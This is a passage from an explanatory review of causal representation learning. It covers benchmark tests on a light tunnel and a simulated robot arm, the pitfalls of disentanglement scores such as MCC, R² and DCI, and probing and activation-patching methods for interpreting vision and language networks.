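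Gamella and colleagues conclude that the contrastive method is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing function. The images have two sources of noise: the camera's sensor, and the sensor's interaction with the light source, which switches on and off 2,000 times a second. The polarizers change the relative strength of the two, so the noise is not simply added to a clean image. The researchers suggest that the method lacks the statistical power to detect interventions through this noise. This seems likely, but the simulator may also miss subtle effects of the lens and the camera's processor. Adding noise to the simulated images would test the noise explanation more directly.

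Apart from the problem with noise, the contrastive method failed in early tests whenever the random variation in the inputs had a nonzero mean.

CITRIS did badly on both kinds of image, so the real camera cannot be the main cause. Gamella and colleagues tried longer training, a different number of codes and other settings, but none of these helped. Unlike the original work, they did not use the true factors to choose among trained models, because nobody would have those values in practice. They saw no sign in the scores they tracked during training that this omission was to blame. They don't know why CITRIS failed, and suggest a simpler test with only the three colours as factors.

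The multiview method, which Yao and colleagues published in 2024, is related to the content and style theorem. It takes two views of the same moment and should keep only the factors that both views depend on. Gamella and colleagues used the same 60,000 images as for the contrastive method and combined them with sensor readings taken at the same moments. One set of readings depends only on the three colours, and two other sensors each measure the angle of one polarizer. Pairing the image with the sensor for θ₂ should therefore produce codes that contain only θ₂.

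The method was partly successful with the colours, but it did not separate the polarizer angles. When it paired the image with an angle sensor, its codes predicted the shared angle barely better than they predicted the other factors. This small gap is partly unavoidable, because the inputs influence one another and so can help to predict one another. But the angle sensor's reading is almost a straight-line function of the angle, so half of the task was nearly trivial. The scores were about as poor on simulated images. Gamella and colleagues suspect that the image encoder never learned the faint traces that the polarizers leave.

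### What a failure in the tunnel means

In Gamella and colleagues' view, a method that fails in such a simple, controlled system will probably fail in more complicated ones, but one that passes may still fail elsewhere.

A failure shows that a method does not work as people can run it today, but it does not disprove the method's theorem, because the real tunnel broke the assumption of noise-free mixing and no training run reaches the ideal solution that a theorem describes. Gamella and colleagues used the original code as far as possible, and first ran each method on data like that in its original paper to make sure their own software was not at fault. They found that choices such as network design and data preparation drastically affected some of the methods. They think the theory is already quite advanced, and that the field now needs reliable implementations at least as much as weaker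 assumptions.

Later papers have used the tunnel for other tasks. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) fits linear probes to the codes that CLIP, a pretrained vision model, computes from tunnel images, and studies how well the probes adapt to new conditions. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same data set as Gamella and colleagues, but predicts a light sensor's reading from the settings of the lights, without the images. As of October 2026, no published method appears to have recovered the five inputs from the images without labels.

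Most tests still use simulated images, whose true factors are known. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), for example, uses *CausalVerse* (2025), a collection of realistic rendered scenes that do not always meet the methods' assumptions. On three still scenes from that collection, one contrastive method reached an average R² of 0.97 but an MCC of only 0.43, which means its codes contained nearly all the information about the factors but mixed the factors together.

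That method aims only to recover the factors as a group, so it did well by its own standard. According to MBZUAI's *Causality meets reality*, a university article about the benchmark, an encoder trained with labels recovered the factors almost perfectly. Encoders of this kind can therefore represent the separate factors, and the failure to find them comes from training without labels.

### Recovering a group of factors

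Acartürk and colleagues aim to recover factors as a group. Their theorem concerns the active block, which is every factor that at least one intervention targets. A set of codes disentangles the block if it is an invertible function of the block's factors and depends on nothing else, so those factors may stay mixed with one another.

For example, moving a lamp changes both the brightness and the direction of the light on an object, but not the height of the camera. No environment changes brightness alone, so the usual guarantees don't apply. The new theorem can still provide two codes that together determine the light's brightness and direction and are unaffected by the camera's height.

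The theorem replaces the first four assumptions in the list above with two conditions:

1. No factor outside the block causes a factor inside it. In the earlier example, reflectance could form a block by itself. The lamp could not, because it responds to the surface.
2. The environments change the block in enough different ways. Put the score differences side by side as the columns of a matrix D, with one row per factor. At almost every combination of factor values, the rank of D must equal the number of factors in the block.

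There must therefore be at least as many interventional environments as factors in the block. But the interventions can be soft, each can change several factors, and the method does not require knowing which ones.

The proof compares D with the same matrix computed from the codes. Let τ be the function that turns the true factors into codes, and J the matrix of its derivatives. The two matrices are related by

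D_codes = (J⁻¹)ᵀ D.

By the first condition, every row of D outside the block is zero. Suppose training finds an encoder for which D_codes is also zero outside a chosen set of codes, and this set has as many codes as the block has factors. Because D has full rank within the block, the factors in the block cannot depend on the remaining codes, so they are a function of the chosen codes alone. Since τ is invertible and the set and the block are the same size, the chosen codes are also a function of those factors alone.

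The codes outside the chosen set may still contain information about the block. This theorem isolates the factors that change between environments, whereas the content and style theorem isolates those that stay the same between two views. This theorem still requires independent samples, a known number of factors, noise-free mixing and perfect reconstruction of every image.

### The joints of a simulated robot arm

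Acartürk and colleagues applied these ideas to a robot arm in a simulator. The factors were the angles of its six joints, and the images were 128-by-128-pixel greyscale pictures from two cameras. The lighting, background and camera positions stayed fixed.

Their main comparison met all the usual assumptions, with a pair of hard interventions for every joint, and did not use the new theorem. For each of 10,000 ordinary poses, they made two new versions per joint, replacing only that joint's angle. This gave 260,000 images from the two cameras.

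Training began with an autoencoder that compressed each image to an 8-by-8 grid of numbers. For each joint, a classifier then learned to distinguish the two versions of the intervention. Such a classifier estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, and the gradient of that estimate is the score difference. Finally, a second autoencoder learned six codes, with a penalty that pushed each joint's score difference into a single code.

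The penalty was essential. In a test on joint 4, the MCC stayed below 0.15 when the second autoencoder learned only to reconstruct its input, but exceeded 0.9 with a suitable penalty.

The comparison was with RoboPEPP, a recent method that learns joint angles from labelled images and had labels for all its training images. The table gives the mean squared error in radians squared. The other columns show the error when the researchers covered part of each test image with a white square 32 or 64 pixels wide. The table includes no results from models retrained for covered images.

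| Joint | Score method, uncovered | 32-pixel square | 64-pixel square | RoboPEPP, uncovered | 32-pixel square | 64-pixel square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.101 | 0.186 | 0.003 | 0.066 | 0.268 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.001 | 0.036 | 0.517 |
| 3 | 0.217 | 0.245 | 0.322 | 0.007 | 0.097 | 0.593 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.082 | 0.258 | 0.003 | 0.053 | 1.891 |
| 5 | 0.198 | 0.225 | 0.298 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.478 |
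| 6 | 0.080 | 0.145 | 0.273 | 0.011 | 0.045 | 0.430 |

On uncovered images, an error of 0.015 corresponds to a typical miss of about 7 degrees, and 0.217 to about 27 degrees. A typical miss of 27 degrees is probably far too large to support any guarantee about a robot's safety. Joints 3 and 5 were hardest because their movement is difficult to see, and the classifiers had trouble distinguishing interventions on them.

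Acartürk and colleagues describe the accuracy as comparable to RoboPEPP's when it has labels for 5 percent of the data. This is fair for joints 1, 2 and 6, but for joint 3, RoboPEPP's error with those labels was 0.134, well below 0.217.

The score method used no joint angles in training, but it needed to know which joint each intervention targeted. It also needed labelled poses afterwards to convert the codes into angles. The researchers used 1,000, and 100 worked nearly as well. They intend the method for robots whose internal state is unavailable or unreliable. However, an arm that can move one joint on command often has sensors that report its angles, which makes labels easy to collect.

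### Covered and darkened images

The white squares increased RoboPEPP's errors by a larger factor, but its errors were much smaller without them. With the 32-pixel square, RoboPEPP was still more accurate on every joint except joint 2. Acartürk and colleagues write that their method had lower error on joints 2 and 4 than even RoboPEPP with all its labels, but they report joint 4 errors of 0.082 for their method and 0.053 for RoboPEPP.

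With the 64-pixel square, which covers a quarter of the image, the score method was more accurate on all six joints, but its errors on joints 3 to 6 were not far below those of always guessing the average angle. The paper reports that recovering a joint that stays hidden from the camera requires additional cameras.

The researchers also changed the brightness of the test images by multiplying every pixel by a constant. Making the images 25 percent brighter had almost no effect, but making them 20 percent darker reduced the correlation between code and angle from 0.68 to 0.20 for joint 5, and from 0.88 to 0.53 for joint 6. The other joints were less affected, although the errors on joints 2 and 4 roughly tripled, to 0.046 and 0.093.

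This change is milder than a cloud passing over the sun, and it is uniform and moves no shadows. The lighting never varied in training, so the encoder had no chance to learn to ignore it. The codes met the conditions for recovering the joint angles under one light, but those conditions don't guarantee recovery under another.

### From separate poses to video

For the experiment based on the new theorem, Acartürk and colleagues replaced separate poses with videos of the arm moving towards a goal. Each of the six environments had 4,000 videos. In each environment, one joint had to turn by at least 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), while the goals for the other joints moved by less than 3 degrees.

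The set-up deliberately broke several of the theorem's assumptions. Successive frames were strongly dependent, every joint moved a little in every environment, and the encoder had up to 32 codes for six factors. There was also no environment without interventions. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish the first half of each video from the second, and used these as a substitute for the true score differences.

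They chose six codes to hold the joint angles and penalised score differences in all the others. With 32 codes and no penalty, a non-linear probe predicted the angles with an R² of 0.23 from the six chosen codes and 0.77 from all 32. With the penalty, the R² values were 0.61 and 0.67. The penalty therefore moved most of the recoverable information into the chosen codes, but some of it was lost. The results come from a single random seed, but they were similar with 8, 12 and 16 codes, and when two joints at a time made the large movements.

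All six joints were targets in this experiment, so the active block contained every factor that varied. This left nothing to separate under the theorem, because any six codes that preserve all the information about six factors are already an invertible function of them. The experiment shows that the penalty can gather information about the arm's pose into a few codes. Lighting and background never changed, so it does not test whether those codes stay free of them. None of the images came from a real camera.

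## How is recovery scored, and when does the score mislead?

Most of the results so far use R², which comes from a probe, and MCC, which comes from matching each factor to one code. A third common score, DCI disentanglement, measures the extent to which each code helps predict only one factor. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) introduced it along with scores for completeness and informativeness.

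To calculate it, a researcher trains a probe to predict every factor from the codes, and records how important each code is to each prediction. With a linear probe, the importance can be the size of the code's weight. Dividing a code's importances by their sum gives shares p₁, …, p_K, one for each of the K factors, and the code's score is

D = 1 + p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K,

with logarithms to base K. D is 1 if the code matters for a single factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to codes with more total importance, so unused codes have no effect. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor and is 1 when a single code predicts it. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are.

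The scores differ in which transformations of the factors they do not penalise. MCC with ordinary correlation allows only reordering and rescaling. With rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values, it also allows a separate rising or falling curve for each factor. R² with a linear probe allows any invertible affine mixture. DCI disentanglement alone guarantees none of these forms of recovery. The guarantees proved in *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) require all three DCI scores to be 1 and as many codes as factors. Under those conditions, a linear probe shows recovery up to order and sign if the factors and codes all have variance 1, and a suitable non-linear probe shows recovery up to an invertible function of each factor.

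### The same codes under different correlations

Suppose the factors a and b each have variance 1, and an encoder returns the codes c₁ = 0.8a + 0.6b and c₂ = 0.6a + 0.8b. A linear probe recovers both factors exactly, so R² is 1. For example, a = (0.8c₁ − 0.6c₂)/0.28. The probe's weights on c₁ for a and b have magnitudes in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, which gives shares of 0.57 and 0.43 and a DCI disentanglement score (D) of about 0.015. By symmetry, c₂ has the same score, so the codes are almost completely entangled by this measure.

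MCC depends on the correlation ρ between a and b. Each factor's correlation with its matching code is

(0.8 + 0.6ρ) / √(1 + 0.96ρ).

The same encoder therefore has an MCC of 0.80 if the factors are independent and 0.98 if their correlation is 0.9. At a correlation of 0.9, a and b are so similar that almost any sum of the two correlates strongly with both. As the correlation becomes more negative, the MCC falls to 0.66 at ρ = −0.75 and then rises towards 1. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that the MCC of such a linear mixture would be 1, but the formula gives 1 only in the limit of perfectly correlated factors.

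DCI can penalize slight mixing too heavily. With independent factors, the codes a + 0.1b and 0.1a + b have an MCC of 0.995 but a DCI disentanglement of only 0.56. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) similarly argues that a code should score highly if it reflects one factor well and the others equally poorly, but DCI gives 0.6 in the paper's example.

DCI scores also depend on the probe, so figures from papers that used different probes are not comparable. Eastwood and Williams scored several models on rendered teapots, first with lasso, a linear probe that pushes small weights to zero, and then with a random forest. With lasso, a plain variational autoencoder scored 0.67 and a β-VAE scored 0.66. With the random forest, their order reversed, at 0.86 and 0.90. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* used gradient-boosted trees fitted to 10,000 images.

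### Testing the scores with constructed codes

Joshi and colleagues released their study in February 2026 and published it at a conference in August. They drew random values for the factors and calculated the codes from those values with a formula they chose, without any images or training. Because they knew exactly how the codes related to the factors, they could attribute any wrong score to the scoring method. Most of their experiments used five factors and 1,000 samples.

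| Setting | MCC | R² of a probe | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed codes, correlated factors | too high | reliable | close to 0 even for moderate mixing |
| independent factors missing | stays at 1 | falls in proportion | depends on the probe |
| redundant factor missing | stays at 1 | right only if one other factor determines it | right only if one other factor determines it |
| many more codes than factors | wrong in both directions | falls for some non-linear codes | too high for mixtures |
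| random codes, few samples | too high | close to 0 | somewhat too high |

When the factors were correlated, the MCC of mixed codes rose as high as 0.97, and the error grew with the number of factors. In the light tunnel, where some inputs influenced others, correlation may also have raised the contrastive method's MCC on simulated images.

R² is reliable here for finding out whether the codes contain a factor. It cannot show that a code leaves a factor out, because a code for one factor also predicts whatever is correlated with it. Yao and colleagues demonstrated this with three encoders that were each supposed to record only the first of three related factors:

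| Encoder | R², first factor | R², second factor | R², third factor | Wrong dependencies (T-MEX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| well trained | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| poorly trained | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| well trained, then mixed with the other two factors | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.00 |

Deliberately mixing the second and third factors into the code lowered their R², which can happen when the added terms cancel part of the existing correlation. Judged by R², the contaminated code would therefore have looked purer than the clean one.

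The last column gives Yao and colleagues' own score, T-MEX. For each factor, a statistical test checks whether the code still depends on it once all the other factors are known. T-MEX counts the results that differ from the intended pattern. A perfect encoder would average up to about 0.1 here, because two of the tests should find no dependence, and each has a 5 percent false-alarm rate. T-MEX handles correlation well, but Joshi and colleagues found that it fails when factors are missing or there are extra codes, and that it returns no value for small samples.

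### Missing factors

Suppose a scene has ten independent factors and the encoder returns a single code that records one of them perfectly. Joshi and colleagues calculate MCC by averaging only over matched pairs, so the score is 1. The average R² over all ten factors is about 0.1, which is a much fairer measure of recovery.

The paper's results for DCI conflict. A proof and a summary figure give a perfect score when nine of the ten factors are lost, but in another experiment the score falls as factors are lost. The choice of probe may explain the difference. A linear probe gives the single code almost no weight for the nine lost factors, so they drop out of the calculation and the disentanglement score (D) is 1. In a decision tree, a code's importance is its share of the splits. When there is only one code to split on, that share is 100 percent for every factor, including the nine that the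 code cannot predict, so D is 0.

*Unsupervised Disentanglement with Tensor Product Representations on the Torus* (2022) corrects for this by multiplying DCI disentanglement by a factor that shrinks when too few codes carry information. In this example, the factor would be 0.1. For MCC, dividing the sum of the correlations by the number of factors, instead of the number of matched pairs, would also give 0.1. Neither correction would be fair if the nine missing factors were redundant.

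### Four quantities in an electrical circuit

To illustrate redundancy, Joshi and colleagues use a current flowing through a resistor. Instruments can measure the temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V separately, but two physical laws connect them:

R = R₀(1 + α(T − T₀)) and V = IR,

where R₀ is the resistance at a reference temperature T₀, and α says how quickly it rises. If R₀ is 100 ohms and α is 0.004 per degree, then at 25 degrees above the reference temperature the resistance is 110 ohms, and a current of 0.2 amperes needs 22 volts. The temperature and the current determine everything else. The list has four factors, but only two can vary freely.

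An encoder that returns only T and I has therefore lost no information. Its MCC is 1, but it would also be 1 if the encoder returned T alone. A linear probe predicts the resistance exactly, because resistance is a linear function of temperature. The probe predicts the voltage only approximately, because voltage depends on the product of current and temperature.

A flexible enough probe could learn that product, but the non-linear probe in Joshi and colleagues' test did not. The test used ten factors, one of which depended on two others. When the encoder left out the dependent factor, R² fell as though it had lost an independent one. When the redundant factor was the cube of another, R² and DCI correctly stayed near 1 without it. Keeping a redundant factor can also lower DCI. If a perfect encoder returns both a factor and its cube, a tree-based probe can use either code to predict either factor.

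The example implies that a scene has no single correct number of factors. A matte patch has a reflectance, an illumination and a brightness in the image, and any two of these determine the third as long as none is zero. An encoder that returns illumination and brightness is perfectly disentangled on a benchmark that lists those two factors, but entangled on one that lists reflectance and illumination, because brightness depends on both. Every recovery score therefore depends on which factors somebody chose to list. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation alone.

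### Surplus codes and chance scores

Large networks usually have far more codes than any benchmark has factors. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, the scores still distinguished mixed codes from unmixed ones when there were twice as many codes as factors, but they became unreliable at higher ratios. For linear mixtures, the DCI disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 with ten.

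MCC rises for mixtures too. If ten codes mix two independent factors of equal variance at evenly spaced angles, the angles are 18 degrees apart, so some code lies within 9 degrees of each factor and correlates with it at 0.988 or more. Those two codes do track the factors, but the other eight are as mixed as before, and nobody could pick out the good ones without knowing the true factors.

MCC understates recovery when several codes share one factor. If an encoder represents an angle by its sine and cosine, the pair determines the angle, but neither code matches it alone. In the tests, MCC was about 0.85 with two codes per factor and 0.65 with ten, although every factor was fully recoverable. Eastwood and Williams found learned codes that resembled the sine and cosine of the camera's angle to the teapot.

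Joshi and colleagues describe R² as robust to extra codes in their summary figure, but in their own experiment it collapses when those codes are non-linear functions of several factors.

Even random codes can have a substantial MCC. With n images, the measured correlation between a factor and a random code typically differs from zero by about 1/√n. The matching then picks the largest of these accidental correlations. If there are m codes, and many more codes than factors, the expected MCC is roughly

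√(2 ln m / n).

For 64 codes and 500 images, the formula gives a chance level of about 0.13. Real chance levels can be well above the formula's estimate. In one comparison the formula gave 0.21 and the measured value was about 0.3, and in another it gave 0.48 and the measured value was about 0.83.

Joshi and colleagues advise distrusting MCC whenever the number of codes exceeds a tenth of the number of images. This rule is crude, because the formula for the chance level depends on the logarithm of the number of codes. At the same one-to-ten ratio, the chance level is 0.21 for 10 codes and 100 images but 0.02 for 4,096 codes and 40,960 images. Scoring random codes directly is safer than relying on the rule or the formula. R² stays near zero for random codes if researchers calculate it on images the probe has not seen. On its own training images, a linear probe with as many codes as images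 can fit noise perfectly.

### What to report together

In a review of 62 papers from 2020 to 2025, Joshi and colleagues found that 25 relied on MCC, nine on R² and two on DCI. None used T-MEX. The metric should match what a paper claims to recover. For example, *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (September 2026) uses MCC where its theory guarantees recovery of each separate factor, and R² where it guarantees recovery only of a group of factors.

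R² and MCC are more informative together, since a high R² with a low MCC suggests that the codes mix factors. Readers also need the same scores for random codes, and the R² of each factor, since an average can hide a missing one. The number of codes also affects the score. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested ordinary autoencoders on photographs of a robot set-up with seven known factors, and found that informativeness rose from 0.75 with five codes to 0.99 with ten.

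If the factors are correlated, a paper should report the correlations. With rendered scenes, a better remedy is to score the encoder on test images whose factors vary independently. But these images may look unlike anything in training, so a low score could reflect unfamiliar combinations of factors rather than codes that mix them.

### Photographs without known factors

Nobody can calculate any of these scores for an ordinary street photograph. It comes with no record of the road's reflectance or the direction of every light, so there are no true values to correlate the codes with or to train a probe to predict.

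People can label some factors by hand. Yao and colleagues applied T-MEX to videos of ants, using labels for whether the ants were grooming and a record of which ants had been exposed to a pathogen. They tested whether a model's output for grooming still depended on exposure once the true behaviour was known. Among models that classified grooming with over 80 percent accuracy, those that showed no such dependence gave less biased estimates of how exposure changes behaviour.

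Labels cover only the factors someone thought to record. A researcher with labels for boats can measure how well the codes predict whether a photograph contains a boat, but cannot use those labels to tell whether the codes also respond to glare on the water.

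## If a variable can be read from a network, does the network use it?

A researcher can find where in a network boats become easy to recognise by running labelled images through it, recording the codes at each layer, fitting a separate linear probe to each layer's codes, and comparing the results. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Alain and Bengio did this with deep image classifiers and found that later layers separated the classes better, as Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi recount in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

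The later layers make information about the image easier to reach, but they cannot add any. Each layer computes its codes from those of the layer before, so whatever a late layer holds about the boat is also in the pixels, where a powerful enough probe could find it.

### How powerful a probe may be

Some researchers want the simplest possible probe, because a powerful one can learn the task itself. For example, a large neural network can learn to find boats from raw pixels, but its success provides no evidence about the network under study. Others want the most powerful probe available, because a weak one can miss much of the information in the network, as the linear probe did when snow and water shared one code.

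The two sides seem to be answering different questions. Testing whether lighting is gone from the codes requires the strongest probe researchers can train. To test whether the next layer could easily pick up the lighting, they need a linear probe, because most layers begin by taking weighted sums of the codes they receive.

For any probe, researchers need to know what it would score without help from the network's training. One control fits the same probe to a network with random weights. Another shuffles the answers the probe is fitted to predict, so that any remaining score reflects the probe and not the network's codes.

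### What a random layer preserves

Spiridonov and colleagues compared trained layers with random ones in nine image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They measured how much of a layer's input a linear probe can rebuild from the layer's output, rather than probing for a factor such as lighting. A convolutional layer applies its filters to one small patch of its input at a time, so they took one patch from each of 40,000 images, computed the layer's output for it, and fitted the probe to rebuild the patch. They calculated R² on patches from 8,000 other images.

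They repeated this with three versions of each layer, all given the same patches: the trained layer, a layer with random weights, and a layer trained together with the decoder just to rebuild the patch.

In seven of the nine networks, the first trained layer had an R² close to 1, while the last had only 0.1 to 0.4 (counting only layers whose filters span more than one pixel). Compression was the main cause of this drop. Four layers of ResNet-50 have the same size and shape, but the patches entering one of them vary in about half as many directions as those entering the others. That layer had an R² of 0.85, while the other three had 0.52, 0.52 and 0.38.

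Training made little difference. Averaged over layers, the R² with trained weights minus the R² with random weights was −0.003 for ResNet-50 and −0.103 for AlexNet, an older network. The difference was negative in eight of the nine networks, although Spiridonov and colleagues consider differences below about 0.01 too small to interpret. Layers trained to rebuild their input had a higher R² than either in nearly every case, so a layer of the same size could have kept more information.

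A random layer can therefore pass on most of the information it receives, so a good probe score does not show that training put the variable there. The study doesn't show which factors survive. A layer could lose much of the information in its input and still make the boat easier for a probe to read.

Larger decoders recovered more from layers that compress their input, so the R² values for those layers are lower bounds. The researchers also ran the shuffled-answer control on all three versions of four layers from each of five networks. A larger decoder still had an R² of 0.1 or more in 42 percent of these 60 cases, so the control failed a standard they had set in advance. The comparison between trained and random weights was more stable, and its sign stayed the same in 18 of 20 cases when they switched from the linear decoder to the largest one.

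### When the probe relies on a correlation

Even a linear probe can owe its score to the choice of images. Let s be how pale a tile is and n how bright the lamp above it is, both with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that one unit in a network computes

u = s + 0.5n.

In the images used to fit the probe, pale tiles usually lie under bright lamps, and the correlation between s and n is 0.8. The covariance of u and s is then 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.4, and the variance of u is 1 + 0.25 + 0.8 = 2.05. The best linear probe predicts s as 1.4/2.05 = 0.68 times u.

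If someone applies this probe to images where the correlation is ρ, its mean squared error is

1 − 2 × 0.683 × (1 + 0.5ρ) + 0.683² × (1.25 + ρ),

and R² is 1 minus this error.

| Correlation of tile and lamp | R², probe fitted at 0.8 | R², probe fitted again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| −0.8 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The unit computes the same sum in every row. At a correlation of 0.8, the lamp's contribution to u helps the probe, because a bright lamp is evidence of a pale tile. Without the correlation, the same contribution only adds error. The unit also looks like a good detector of the lamp in the first set of images, where a linear probe for n has an R² of 0.82, but the R² falls to 0.20 when the factors are independent.

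The earlier advice to use images whose factors vary independently therefore applies to fitting a probe as well as to scoring an encoder.

### Position, size and pose in the monkey brain

Neuroscientists use the same kind of probe on recordings from the brain. In monkeys, visual signals pass through a series of areas that ends in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which is important for recognising objects. Neurons in IT respond to an object anywhere within a large part of the visual field, so many researchers assumed that IT discards the object's position to recognise it wherever it appears.

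In 2016, however, Hong, Yamins and colleagues found that all the properties they measured, including an object's position, size and pose, were easier to read from monkeys' inferior temporal (IT) cortex than from earlier visual areas. The monkeys saw pictures of 64 objects with random positions, sizes and poses, each pasted onto an unrelated photograph so that the background gave no clue to the object's category. Stanford lecture slides describe a similarly surprising result in an artificial network: training on categories also improved the estimation of position, "even though the goal was to become INVARIANT to position".

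Large receptive fields (the regions of the view to which neurons respond) don't necessarily destroy information about position. One neuron that responds anywhere in the left half of the view gives little information about where an object is, but the combined responses of many neurons with different, overlapping regions can locate it. *Position Information Encoded by Population Activity in Hierarchical Visual Areas* reports that an object's position, especially its horizontal position, could be predicted from brain scans of high-level visual areas about as accurately as from scans of low-level ones.

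None of this shows what the brain does with the information. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (2026) finds that orientation can be decoded all the way from the first visual area to IT in macaques, and suggests it may serve different purposes at different stages.

In a newer experiment, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026, *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*) compared three monkeys that had learned to tell eight objects apart with three that had not. They measured performance by d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as the objects become easier to distinguish. Monkeys that already knew how the task worked had a d′ of 0.50 at the start of training and eventually reached 2.82. A linear decoder reading from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of the untrained monkeys already had a d′ of 2.70. The comparison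 is inexact because the decoder learned from labels and the recordings came from different animals, but it is still good evidence that IT held the information well before the monkeys could act on it.

Training raised the decoder's d′ to 3.31, a much smaller change than the one in behaviour. Sörensen and colleagues conclude that most of the learning took place after IT. Recordings from trained monkeys also gave readings that were about 21 percent more accurate for position and about 50 percent more accurate for size, but no more accurate for rotation. The monkeys were rewarded only for identifying the right object, so a variable can evidently become easier to read without being part of the task.

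### A code that the classifier ignores

The gap between reading and use is easiest to see in a tiny network. Suppose its last layer has two codes, the paleness s and the lamp brightness n, and it accepts a tile when

1 × s + 0 × n > 0.

A probe reads n perfectly, with an R² of 1. But the classifier gives the code for n a weight of zero, so changing it cannot alter the decision. Sevetlidis's construction does the same in a network of any size by adding a code that the network's final part ignores.

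In a large network, later layers combine each code with thousands of others, and nobody can find the answer by looking at one weight. Researchers instead change the code and watch the output. They do this by erasing a direction, swapping activations between two inputs, or steering. (Activations are simply the values that a network's units take for a given input.)

### Erasing a direction

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of codes. Let v be that direction, scaled to length 1, and let the codes z have a mean of zero. Erasing the direction replaces z with

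z′ = z − (v · z)v,

and the rest of the network then runs on z′. If the decisions stay the same, the network probably did not need the direction. In the tiny network, erasing the lamp's direction, (0, 1), changes nothing, while erasing the tile's direction, (1, 0), leaves the classifier with no information.

This works only if the probe has found the right direction. Suppose the second code is a noisy measurement of the lamp, n plus random noise of variance 1, and the classifier still uses only the first code, s. If the researcher fits a probe for the lamp on images where tile and lamp have a correlation of 0.8, the best linear probe is

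0.59 × (first code) + 0.26 × (second code).

The supposed lamp direction lies mostly along the first code, which represents the tile, because the tile's paleness predicts the lamp better than the noisy measurement does. Erasing that direction replaces the first code with 0.17 times its old value minus 0.37 times the second code. This makes the classifier's decisions nearly worthless, so the researcher wrongly concludes that it relied on the lamp. If the tile and lamp vary independently in the images, the probe gives the first code no weight, and erasing the probe's direction leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, as it should.

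An erasure test can also miss a variable that the network uses. Removing a linear direction may leave the same information in a non-linear form, as the methods for removing nuisances showed. Large networks can also have backup parts that are normally inactive and take over when another part fails. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite evidence of such backups in language models.

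### Swapping activations

Swapping, which many papers call activation patching, avoids the blank that erasure leaves by inserting a value from another real input. Makelov and colleagues explain it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris":

1. Run the model on this sentence.
2. Store the activations of one part of the model, such as a layer.
3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that part's activations with the stored ones.

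If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", that part matters for recalling where a landmark is.

For a vision model, the two inputs could be renderings of the same tile under a dim lamp and a bright one. Only the lamp differs, so any effect of swapping activations must come from that difference. If the classifier's estimate of the tile's paleness follows the swapped activations, the lamp affects that estimate through this part of the network.

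A whole layer usually contains many variables, so researchers often swap only one direction v. With activations z_A and z_B for the two inputs, the new activations for B are

z_B + (v · z_A − v · z_B)v.

Everything perpendicular to v keeps its value from B. This can produce an effect even when the network has no such variable, although it looks like a more precise version of the same test.

### The dormant direction

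Makelov and colleagues show how this happens in a layer with two codes. The first code differs between two inputs, but later layers don't use it. Changing the second code would change the output, but it has the same value for both inputs, so it is normally dormant. For example, if the codes are (1, 0) for input A and (−1, 0) for input B, and the output equals the second code, then the output is 0 for both inputs.

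The researcher now swaps along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections of A and B onto v are 0.71 and −0.71, so the swap adds 1.41v, or (1, 1), to B's codes, giving (0, 1). The output changes from 0 to 1, even though neither input ever produces a second code of 1 and, in normal operation, this layer transmits nothing about the difference between A and B. The swap therefore wrongly suggests that this difference controls the output through v.

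Swapping the whole layer exposes the illusion in this example, because B's codes become (1, 0) and the output stays at 0.

Methods that search for a direction by optimising its effect on the output are especially likely to find such diagonals. Makelov and colleagues found one in a real language model, in a task where the model has to work out which of two named people receives something. The direction seemed to carry the order of the names, but it was in a layer that earlier analysis had found to contribute almost nothing. They found the same effect in the recall of facts, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact in a layer that does not appear to store it.

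The direction could instead be real, with its effect normally cancelled by another direction. In the example, swapping along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, lowers the output by 1, so the layer can be described as having two active directions with opposite effects. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but they doubt this one. Their results suggest that such a pair exists in nearly every layer of a certain type that lies between two communicating parts of a model, and they think it would be odd for networks to compute so many variables only to cancel them.

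They still think the method can work. In the same task, they found a direction that does carry the order of the names, and they confirmed it with further experiments on how the model computes and passes on this information. The direction was in the residual stream, the shared channel to which each layer adds its output. They argue that illusions are less likely there. The algebra doesn't depend on the input being text, so a vision model with the same kind of layers needs the same checks.

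### A map that does all the work

Besides showing the effect of one variable, researchers sometimes want to show that a network follows a particular algorithm, such as estimating the illumination and then dividing the measured light by it. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a theory for such claims, partly to prevent "just-so" stories unrelated to the network's internal workings. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if every change to one of the algorithm's variables has a matching change inside the network with the same effect on the output.

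To test this, researchers look for a reversible map from the network's activations to a set of codes, some of which represent the algorithm's variables. They swap one of those codes between two inputs, map the result back to activations, and run the rest of the network. The score is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

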